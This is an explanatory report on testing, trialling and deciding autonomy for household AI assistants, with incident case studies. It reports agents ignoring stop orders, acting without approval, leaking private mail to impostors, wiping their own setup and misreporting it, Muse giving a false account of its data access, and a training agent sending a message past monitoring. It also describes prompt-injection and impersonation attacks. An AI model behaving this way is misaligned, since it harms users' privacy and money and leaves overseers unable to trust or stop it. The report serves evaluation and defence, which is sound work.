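Testing works well for common, ordinary mistakes. If the household tolerates errors in 2% of account changes, 149 trials without an error would show that the assistant's error rate is below that limit. A real assistant will probably make some errors, so the provider may prefer to measure the rate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96 errors, or 4,800 trials if the rate is 2%.

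| Threshold | Clean independent trials | Can testing establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in under 2% of account changes | 149 | Yes, for the kinds of task sampled |
| Serious over-reach in under 1 in 10,000 changes | 30,000 | Perhaps, with thousands of varied scenarios and a very good grader |
| Attack success under 1% | 299 | Only for the attackers and effort tested |
| Attack success under 0.009% | 33,000 | Not for future attackers |
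| Savings emptied less than once per million user-years | 3 million user-years | No, so the assistant shouldn't have access to them |

An enforced limit can make a threshold much easier to test. The household's $50 card limit, for example, reduced expected losses as much as cutting the attack success rate from 1% to 0.025% would have. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.025% would take about 12,000 clean trials, compared with 299 for 1%. The provider would still need to check the card limit, but could do so without predicting what an attacker will write.

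Limited use by real households can provide evidence that invented attacks can't. Demonstrating a rate below one takeover per 1,000 user-years takes about 3,000 user-years without one, which 12,000 households would accumulate in three months. This only works if somebody would notice a takeover. The households also aren't fully independent, because one email could fool many of their assistants. Criminals may ignore 12,000 households and start writing attacks when there are 10 million. Three months without a takeover would therefore justify adding households gradually, with the payment cap still in place and outgoing mail restricted to companies on a fixed list.

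## Limited trials and the first mass releases

A limited trial lets real people use the assistant while it can do only limited damage. It exposes the assistant to conditions that a fake household can't provide, such as years of genuine mail, real criminals, and an owner who is distracted or shares her phone with a child. It also shows whether anyone notices when something goes wrong.

A limited trial is a poor way to measure rare failures, though. Suppose 200 people use the assistant for eight weeks, and it makes a total of 500 changes a week to their accounts. If it gets 2% of the changes wrong, the trial will reveal about 80 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly a fifth. But the trial covers only 31 user-years, about a hundredth of the 3,000 needed to check the limit on takeovers. So the provider still needs attack tests and has to cap losses during the trial.

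### From dummy accounts to real households

Testers can begin by using the real product with test accounts. They need a working email address, a prepaid card with $50 on it, and a phone with ordinary apps and the assistant's default settings. The shops and broadband companies are real, so testers pay for whatever the assistant orders. They can also post the email address on public pages to attract real scams. Only the testers' own money and data are at risk, so this is a good time to find out what the assistant does with permissions nobody thought about.

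The next testers are employees who agree to take part. They know how to report a fault and can often help engineers find its cause. But they are unusual users, and their version of the product may differ from the one customers will get. Meta's staff use different versions of Muse from the public, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Employees also can't consent for other people whose private information is in their accounts, such as a sister who once emailed about a diagnosis.

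Trials among employees can also do harm. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an internal agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed company and user data to employees not authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Employees' assistants therefore need the same access limits as everyone else's.

The provider can then invite a few hundred outside volunteers, and later a few thousand. It caps spending on their cards, lets the assistant send mail only to approved companies, keeps it away from savings, and promises to refund losses, which also gives volunteers a reason to report them. If too many people volunteer, the provider can choose participants by lottery and ask the others to record their own bills and mistakes. This would show how often households without an assistant pay late fees or sign bad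 contracts.

Each group should stay at the same size long enough for slow failures to appear. A contract the assistant failed to cancel shows up on the next month's bill, and a planted memory may have no effect until the energy contract comes up for renewal.

### What to log and how to find silent failures

For every action, the log should record:

- the version of the assistant and what started the session
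- what the assistant had read, and which permission it used to read it
- what the user approved, if anything
- what changed in the account, and what the assistant told the user

The provider also has to count exposures, such as emails read, payments attempted and hours of unattended work, because ten wrong payments in 1,000 attempts is a much higher error rate than ten in a million. Since the logs will contain private letters, only a few auditors should see them, and the provider should delete them when the trial ends.

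Users can't report a leak they never saw, so the provider should compare the log with bank statements and companies' records. Auditors should also review a random sample of sessions, including ones where the assistant reported success or did nothing. Participants can also review a list of the assistant's actions each month.

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest by catching some twice, and the same method works for failures. Suppose users report 40 failures. Auditors check the same sessions without seeing the reports and find 50, of which 10 are also on the users' list. The auditors therefore found a quarter of the failures that users reported. If they found a quarter of all failures, the total is

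**40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200**

The two lists contain 80 different failures, so by this estimate both groups missed about 120 more. The estimate assumes that one group is no more likely to find a failure if the other group found it. In practice, both groups will notice a double payment and both may miss a less obvious leak, so the true total is probably higher.

### When to stop the trial

The provider should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. Some events should stop the trial immediately, however rare they are: another person's data appearing in a user's session, a payment above the cap, an assistant that keeps going after its user tells it to stop, or a gap in the log.

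The trial needs a numerical rule for when ordinary mistakes should stop it. With 500 changes a week, a 2% limit allows an average of ten errors a week. An assistant exactly at the limit would make 16 or more errors in about 5% of weeks by chance, so a rule that stopped the trial at 16 errors in a week would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping this assistant during the eight weeks. Stopping at 20 would cut that chance to under 3%, but would take longer to catch an assistant whose error rate was slightly above the limit. A false alarm does little harm when only 200 people are taking part, so the provider can use the stricter limit of 16 early on.

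A trial also needs a switch that cancels every participant's cards and access keys without requiring any action by the model. The person in charge of the switch shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Researchers tried something close to a dummy-account trial in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, stored files, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers didn't restrict the agents' tools, and the agents could rewrite their own standing instructions.

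Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers from the lab and its collaborators used the agents and tried to break them. Many of them posed as strangers with no authority over the agents. They found at least ten significant security breaches and many other serious failures.

| What a researcher did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Asked for other people's emails, claiming to be short of time | Listed 124 emails, then handed over the text of nine |
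| Asked for whole emails instead of the Social Security number in one of them | Sent the number, bank details and medical details, after refusing a direct request for the number |
| Took the owner's display name in a new private chat | Accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrative access |
| Persuaded the agent to follow a rulebook that the researcher could edit | Tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server |
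| Asked two agents to keep replying to each other | Exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| Sent about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments | Stored them until the mail server stopped working |
| Complained that the agent had named him in a public post | Deleted memories and agreed to leave the server, until its owner overruled it |

In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash had asked the researcher to confirm the wipe beforehand, but she had no right to approve it.

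The agents resisted some attacks. One agent refused to act on encoded instructions, instructions inside an image and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or edit stored emails directly. Two agents rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking the owner through one of those accounts, so a real impostor could have reassured them.

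The crude injections mostly failed, but plausible requests from people with no authority often worked. This pattern should worry a household, because an assistant might refuse to tell a stranger the sister's diagnosis but still reveal it by sending last week's emails to a stranger who asks for them to "finish the paperwork."

The paper presents eleven case studies and five further attempts that the agents resisted, but these counts don't give an attack success rate, because the researchers chose which cases to describe and didn't record every failed attempt. Several of them had tried to impersonate the owner without success before somebody found the new private chat. The eleven cases also aren't all breaches that occurred during the two weeks. One describes two agents successfully helping each other, another concerns a model provider cutting off answers on political topics, and the last happened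 after the two weeks were over.

A single example is enough for a case study to show that a failure is possible. This one shows that the set-up did not reliably keep private mail from strangers. Shapira and colleagues make no broader claim, and they describe the system as early-stage. The study also provides little evidence about long periods of unattended work, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. A hosted assistant with tighter controls might do much better under the same attacks, or it might fail in other ways.

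### OpenClaw's first users

OpenClaw reached the public without staged trials of this kind. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw an advantage in hobbyists using it first, because others could learn from them before businesses tried it. But he said in Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026) that the average user might want to stay away.

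In the best-known accident, in late February, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she ordered it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. She later called the incident a "rookie mistake", 404 Media reported in *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

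She seems to have been too hard on herself. She had given a clear instruction, and the product gave her no dependable way to enforce it or to stop the agent remotely. Email credentials without permission to delete would have protected the inbox whatever the model did.

Other problems came from the software around the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. He warned, according to Krebs on Security, that an outsider could use such a page to get the agent's passwords, access keys and months of private messages. The outsider could also change what the owner saw, which would defeat any safeguard that relied on the owner reading the assistant's messages.

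O'Reilly also showed how easily someone could spread a malicious add-on through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of skills. His experiment did not measure how many criminals did this. The 131 ClawHub skills in the PASB tests don't indicate the number either, since a skill that can transfer money is risky even if its author is honest. Shea-Blymyer pointed out that OpenClaw decides for itself when to use a skill and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in its permissions can become a serious one.

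A separate attack installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The makers of Cline, an AI programming assistant, had set up a Claude agent to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January, an attacker submitted a report with an instruction in its title, then used further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. A count of OpenClaw incidents might include all of the resulting installations, although they provide almost no evidence of how OpenClaw behaves for people who chose it.

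### Muse at launch

Muse went through internal trials. Meta delayed its release in April to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar" for release.

Employees were still reporting mixed results in the week of the launch. One praised Muse for helping to arrange a honeymoon in Indonesia. Another said that when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, the agent got around its restrictions and exposed private iCloud photos. Someone else had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without mentioning them. After a similar failure, a household relying on it to watch for a cheaper tariff might conclude that none had appeared.

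Outsiders then found security flaws. Security researcher Patrick Wardle identified one that could have let attackers redirect a user's dictated requests to their own servers, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*.

### Messages from apps the user hadn't connected

In September, Inc. columnist Jason Aten was texting his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor. Aten remembered refusing Muse access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

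When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen only notifications. Aten then found that Muse had been copying the message database on his Mac and had reached row 187,462. He hadn't granted full disk access, which an app should need to read that database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. David Singleton of Meta posted responses that appeared to blame Aten. A Meta spokesperson attributed the incident to a bug that the company had fixed and denied that it was a security or privacy failure, according to Infobae.

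It isn't clear how many messages those rows represent or how Muse got access to them. But Muse gave a harmless explanation that the synchronization record contradicted, which shows why an investigator shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own actions.

Two months later, a Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She hadn't connected Signal to Muse and didn't recall being asked for access to other apps. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test how this could happen. The Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, describes the tests.

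Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities use their computers. Muse had received these permissions during set-up, and it didn't use Meta's tool for connecting apps. An iPhone blocked the same requests. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse read messages the device had already decrypted for the user, so it hadn't broken Signal's encryption.

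The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee got her reminder without asking for it. The tests therefore confirm that Muse could access the messages, but they do not show how often it reads them without being asked.

Meta says that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Another employee said that Muse's default set-up on Android included access to notifications, while Google says people must deliberately grant it. Even if every user tapped "allow", some may not have understood what they were permitting, because a set-up screen can get permission without explaining what it covers. Somebody who lets an assistant see notifications may expect it to notice a delivery alert, but not to read her sister's encrypted messages.

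### How Apple and Google responded

In October, Apple announced further controls on apps' access to data and said that some developers had used full disk access in ways that could put users at risk, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Apple's response may matter more than a change to Muse's instructions, because an operating system can enforce a limit whatever the model attempts.

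On 16 November, Apple released a test version of its Mac software that separates accessibility access from broader control of the device. Reuters reported that the update sharply restricts how developers can use the accessibility tools, adds permissions designed for agents and effectively closes the route to Signal messages. But permissions already granted stay in effect, according to IBTimes UK. Someone who set up Muse in October may therefore have to withdraw its access herself.

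Google said it was considering changes to give people more control. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to be able to mark their apps off-limits to agents, and operating systems to enforce this. This would protect both the sister and the owner, since neither would have to understand a set-up screen.

### Leaks or inventions

On 18 November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described messages from Muse that seemed meant for other people. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions, many from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

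One employee's usual update on fishing weather and tides also said that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told Muse about any bank account and feared the figures were somebody else's. Others got messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. Muse offered to contact a seller about a coffee table for one employee, then told him it had used details of a delivery that didn't seem to be his.

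Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was inventing the information or passing on other people's.

The hallucination theory is plausible. According to Infobae, a member of the Muse team told colleagues in early November that the false messages seemed to come from instructions that pushed the agent to write to users between sessions. A model that must send a message but has nothing to report may well make something up. The same person said that the inventions were often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Exact dollars and cents don't prove that a balance is real, and neither does the agent's remark about the coffee table, given how wrong its explanation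 to Aten was.

But Roberts said "many", not all. In September, a Muse team member had described a similar report as a temporary glitch, resolved the same day. The bank balances arrived later, in November. Meta could settle individual cases by tracing the source of each message's text, or by checking whether the same details appeared in another user's data. A published result from an outside auditor would be more convincing than the spokesperson's summary.

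Some of the reported failures cost money. Muse made up prices for products employees had bought, and told other employees about transactions that never happened. It enrolled one employee's dog in an insurance plan at $888 a month instead of $200. The household's $400 card cap would have blocked that payment.

Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta says every purchase needs approval, so either the safeguard failed, the employee had a version without it, or he approved something without realizing what it was. The log should show which of these happened. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for the agent's actions, so a customer might have to bear such a loss.

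### Why these incidents don't give a rate

By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. Dividing the two dozen incidents by downloads, which gives about one in 400,000, does not produce a valid incident rate because the reports came only from employees. Nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse or for how long. If 24 employees each had one serious incident, the rate would be 1.2% among 2,000 users but about 0.05% among 50,000. Both totals are hypothetical, and either is consistent with the Reuters report.

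The posts also aren't a complete list of failures. Reuters saw only a selection, and employees could report only what they noticed. A booking is easier to notice than a silent failure to watch for tickets. Some bugs may also be counted more than once, since several people could have described the same one.

A large product will produce alarming stories even if it rarely fails. Meta says that about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day. If every download had led to an account, which is unlikely, that would be 2.5 million users a day. If one in a million daily users experienced a serious failure, there would be two or three such failures every day.

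Even if Muse had more published incidents than dots or Gemini, that wouldn't show that Muse is less safe. The products have different numbers of users and different permissions, and reporters happened to see Meta's internal posts. A fair comparison would require each company to publish its number of failures of a stated severity per 1,000 user-days and explain how it looked for those failures.

Testers can still use the incidents as a list of things to test. If an assistant has booked one trip without permission, they should try to reproduce the failure, whether its true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10 million.

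### Which tests could have caught the failures

| Failure | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox | Compare the agent's closing message with the state of the account |
| An agent sent out private details inside whole emails | Ask for private facts indirectly, with an attacker who adapts |
| An impostor succeeded in a new private chat | Repeat failed attacks in a fresh session |
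| OpenClaw deleted Yue's email | Give it a long clean-up job with an "ask first" rule, then try to stop it remotely |
| O'Reilly's malicious skill | Submit a harmful add-on and see whether reviewers or software stop it |
| OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet | Run an ordinary security scan of the default set-up |
| Muse stopped watching for tickets | Leave it running for days and make tickets appear at random times |
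| Muse sent unexplained bank balances | Put unique fake balances in one account and look for them in others; also check unprompted messages for invented facts |
| Muse chose insurance at $888 a month | Repeat purchases many times and grade errors by cost |
| Muse booked a stay without permission | Use matched tasks in which the user has and hasn't agreed to book |
| Muse read messages from unconnected apps | Install it with default settings and put unique messages in apps the tester hasn't connected |

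These failures were harder to catch than they seem in hindsight. A tester can't try every combination of app, device and permission, and even a test that could have caught a failure might have missed it when it was run. But employees had reported the exposed photos and the unreliable ticket watching by the week of the launch, so a lack of testing wasn't the problem in those cases.

The Signal reminder is the failure a simulated household was least likely to reveal. A simulation's designers choose which apps it contains, and they would have had little reason to include one that the assistant wasn't supposed to use. A tester with an ordinary Android phone, Muse's default settings and a friend to send a Signal message could probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

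## Deciding whether to release, extend or withdraw autonomy

After a limited trial, the provider has error rates, attack results, a list of limits that testers failed to break, and a log of what went wrong in real homes. It still has to decide what the assistant may do. An attack success rate of 1.3% is far too high if a fooled assistant can email a sister's diagnosis to a stranger, but tolerable if the worst it can do is put a false appointment in the calendar. A safety case explains why the results are good enough for one particular use.

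### A safety case for the household

A safety case starts with a claim about a stated use and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets one out for a programming agent at RobotCorp, the company in its test scenario. That case also includes warrants (what a step in the argument depends on) and defeaters (what could undo a claim). Writing down the defeaters is useful because the people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed.

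For the household, the main claim might be that the current version of the assistant can manage the bills at the approval tier without exceeding the harm limits the provider set before testing. Five smaller claims support it. All the evidence in this table is invented, and the attack results come from the example test described earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | 60 errors in 5,000 account changes (1.2%) | Real websites may be harder than the simulated ones |
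| It stays within its authorization | 3 serious over-reaches in 2,000 tasks that tempted it | Nobody can test a limit that nobody thought of |
| It resists manipulation | 40 successes in 3,000 attempts (1.3%) | Someone may invent a better attack |
| It can do little damage if fooled | In three weeks of full control, testers couldn't spend more than $400 or send data to anyone off the owner's list | A criminal could take over an account on the list |
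| People can correct its mistakes | Owners refused 70% of planted harmful requests, and a drill cancelled every card and access key within a minute | Nobody can unsend an email |

Attackers succeeded 40 times, so the case depends on successful attacks causing only small losses. At 11 attempts per user per year, attackers fool the assistant about 0.15 times a year. If the owner approves 30% of the resulting requests and each approved request costs the full $400, the expected loss is about $18 per user per year.

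This step could be wrong because a convincing email might fool nearly every owner as well as the assistant. But even if owners approved everything, the loss would rise only to about $59 a year, so the argument about money doesn't depend much on how carefully they read. The argument about private mail is more fragile, because if the list of permitted recipients also failed, there could be nearly 150 leaks per 1,000 user-years, and the provider's limit is one. An auditor with a week for this safety case should therefore spend most of it trying to get data past the list.

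*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, makes a general argument for building a case this way. It argues that because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, neither testing alone nor a single layer of enforcement can provide enough assurance for safety-critical uses. The paper cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, though it acknowledges that such results are consistent with its argument but don't prove it.

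A provider can also write a safety case before it has all the evidence. RobotCorp's managers were deciding whether to fund more work, so their case argued only that the company could justify deployment later if it built the specified controls and the evidence met its objectives. A similar case would suit a provider that wants permission to begin a limited trial.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company's first guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out. They don't apply to the decision to release a product such as dots.

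### An example table for the four tiers

A provider can turn its tolerances into a table of conditions for each tier of autonomy. The numbers below are examples for the invented household, and another provider would need to work out its own.

| Tier | Errors allowed | Attack success allowed | Limits enforced by software | Evidence | What withdraws the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 5% of reports | 5% | No sending, buying or changing anything | Varied tasks and adaptive attacks | Another person's data appears in a report |
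| Reversible | 5% of changes | 2% | Drafts can't leave the account, and a saved copy exists of everything changed | The same, plus a test of every undo | An undo fails |
| Approval | 3% of changes | 2% | $400 cap, data sent only to listed companies | The same, plus planted requests and testers in control of the assistant | It acts without approval, or owners catch fewer than 70% of planted requests |
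| Open-ended | 2% of changes | 0.009% | $400 cap, no access to savings | The same, plus 3,000 user-years at the approval tier without a takeover | Any leak of private mail, or any payment above the cap |

The values in the attack column depend on what an attacker gains at each tier. At the read-only tier, a 5% attack success rate means about one misleading report every two years, which the owner can ignore. At the approval tier, a 2% rate costs at most $26 a year if the owner catches 70% of the harmful requests.

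A fixed list of recipients would defeat the purpose of the open-ended tier, because the assistant has to write to companies the owner has never heard of. Without the list, only the model's resistance to manipulation protects the sister's letter, so the household's original, much stricter limit of 0.009% applies.

Suppose the provider applies for the open-ended tier with the assistant from the safety case. The assistant's error rate of 1.2% is within the limit, the cap works, and it can't reach the savings. But its attack success rate of 1.3% is nearly 150 times the limit, which is enough on its own to fail the tier, so the household gets the approval tier instead. The good results elsewhere can't make up for this, because a lower error rate on tariffs doesn't keep anybody's mail private.

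One alternative to waiting for a better model is to redraw the tier so that the assistant acts without asking only when it deals with companies on the owner's list. This removes the main route for leaks, and with a $50 cap on unapproved payments, attacks that succeed 1.3% of the time would cost about $7 a year. The assistant could then renew the car insurance without asking but would need approval before contacting a new insurer.

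### Extending and withdrawing a tier

Raising an assistant's autonomy tier should require a full review, but a withdrawal event, such as a leak, should lower the tier automatically, without waiting for debate about whether it was a special case. Permission should also lapse whenever the provider changes the model, and resume only once the new version passes the tests.

The cause determines how many users lose the tier. If an email fools one household's assistant, the provider should lower the tier for everybody. If one owner approves every request within a second, only her assistant needs tighter limits. Withdrawal can also cause harm, such as a late fee if the assistant loses access to the payment card on the day the water bill is due. The assistant should therefore keep enough access to give the owner a list of unfinished jobs.

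An incident at OpenAI shows that a fast off-switch isn't enough. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. But on 20 September, an agent in training got a message out to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software took up to 15 minutes to notice, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work only after 2.5 hours. A provider should measure the whole delay from incident to shutdown, because an email campaign could reach every household in 2.5 hours.

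OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. A provider could follow the same steps before restoring a tier.

### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI moves a model from research to internal use to public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A model that employees use for real work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it.

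Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks its most advanced models with an automated system and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organizations also test the most capable models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine release decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

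These reviews can affect releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorization in tests. No numerical threshold for an assistant appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The framework's High and Critical levels grade dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and don't limit how often an assistant may buy something without permission.

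Outside scrutiny of OpenAI is growing. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes source code, training data and monitoring systems in its list of what they may see.

Apollo's assignment resembles a safety case. Its team of six has four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

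Critics consider the access too narrow. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sam Altman had promised assessors the same access as an employee, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of them can read the company's Slack and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The scope of the assessments matters more to a household than the access, because the first ones cover models during training and internal use and so won't establish whether dots can be trusted with a payment card.

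### Meta's model card

In October 2026, Meta released a model called Muse Wonder, which will soon power more of the Muse assistant. Its model card assesses hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and the risk of people losing control of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Meta judged the remaining risk in each area moderate or lower with its protections in place. A government would worry most about these dangers, but the household's main risks are wrong payments and leaked letters.

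Meta also recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions, which means staying at the approval tier. Muse requires this confirmation for purchases, but Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) confirms that it does not necessarily do so for other tasks. If a standing permission can cover sending emails, the product allows more autonomy than the model card recommends.

Meta, like OpenAI, does not appear to have published a numerical threshold for its assistant. SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* mentions a harmful-action rate of 0% in tests of misbehaviour by agents, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Fifty runs without a harmful action would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a fuller safety report "soon".

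An earlier release suggests that weakness against prompt injection doesn't by itself stop Meta from launching a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the model was susceptible to adaptive attacks when it acted as an agent, and Meta released it for the Meta AI chatbot. That may have been reasonable for a chatbot with few powers, but it would be harder to defend for an assistant with access to someone's inbox.

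The main outside check on Muse is its bug bounty. According to Sheasha, it pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. That gives skilled people a good reason to look for such attacks, but it doesn't produce an attack success rate.

### A published readiness score

The July 2026 framework *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* does have public cut-offs. Bousetouane gives an agent four scores out of 100, for its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and tools (Q), evidence that it complies with the relevant rules (C), and the company's control over it, such as who approved it and how to roll it back (G). With equal weights, the index is

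**(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)**

The index is a geometric mean, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An agent with three scores of 90 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of 72.5 but an index of about 62. In Bousetouane's trial, an agent needed 65 to count as ready with caveats and 85 to count as ready. A critical defect capped the index at 64, too low for either rating. Missing evidence also blocks release, so a company can't pass by leaving a test out.

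He tried the index on 12 set-ups, combining three models with good or poor instructions in healthcare and finance. He then tested each set-up in a separate ten-turn exam. The three that scored above 85 on the index all passed. Of the three that scored between 65 and 85, two failed, including one with the same score, 80, as the one that passed. Twelve set-ups are too few to establish where the cut-offs belong, but the results give little support to releasing an agent at 65.

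The study is more convincing about how much the set-up matters. A mid-sized model made errors in 49.8% of turns with poor instructions and weakly specified tools, and in 0.5% with good instructions and well-specified tools. The turns were deliberately difficult and the models were old, so neither figure predicts the error rate in a household. Still, the gap is another reason to review the whole product and not only the model.

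The index also doesn't measure rates of harm, such as how many letters will leak per 1,000 user-years at a score of 85, and the trial didn't include personal assistants. The validation is Bousetouane's own, though the software is open source and anyone can rerun it.

### What laws and standards require

Most of the best-known standards cover how companies manage risk but don't set a maximum failure rate. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how organizations can map, measure, manage and govern their risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A company could meet those requirements and still sell an assistant that is fooled by fake invoices, because a management standard doesn't measure a product's resistance to them.

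OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes lists of the main risks in language-model applications, including prompt injection and giving a model more power than it needs. The lists are good checklists for testers, but completing them doesn't certify that an assistant is safe.

The EU AI Act bases a company's duties on the risk and intended use of its system. A system that decides whether people get credit faces strict requirements. An assistant that compares broadband deals for its owner probably doesn't face them, although its maker may have other duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The code and the California law mainly cover severe risks from the most powerful models, so complying with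 them wouldn't show that an assistant is ready to pay bills.

Certification may come first in payments. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, started a working group on authentication for agents in April 2026, according to Forkast, and Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol. Such schemes could let a shop confirm that an order comes from a known assistant acting for a real customer, but they wouldn't show whether somebody had fooled the assistant into placing it.

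Governments can also act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The outcome could affect how carefully companies test, but a lawsuit over past incidents doesn't set the standard a provider's next release must meet.

### Who bears the losses

Product terms tend to put the losses on users, as Muse's do. Meta's general terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, also disclaim all warranties and any liability for lost data or indirect losses, as far as the law allows. The crypto wallet MetaMask holds people who give an agent their credentials fully responsible for its actions, and accepts no responsibility for losses from an authorized agent's "unintended autonomous behavior". Users of Moltbook, Meta's social network for agents, are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do,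 according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

Consumer law can override such terms, though how far it does so for assistants is mostly unsettled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for some kinds of harm without proving negligence. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, which are the household's two main worries.

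The terms also affect the provider's incentives. If the owner bears the $400 loss, the provider gains nothing by preventing it, except that it might keep a customer. A provider that refunded losses up to the cap would have a direct financial reason to lower the attack success rate. Its tolerances would also be more believable, because it would be paying for its own mistakes.

### Banks and retailers that block agents

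Even if the provider grants the open-ended tier, other companies can refuse to deal with the assistant. Reuters reports in *Not a-Muse-d!* (The Straits Times) that some banks and retailers have responded to the risks by blocking agents. They have their own reasons, since a bank may have to refund a fraudulent payment and a shop may have to take back an unwanted order.

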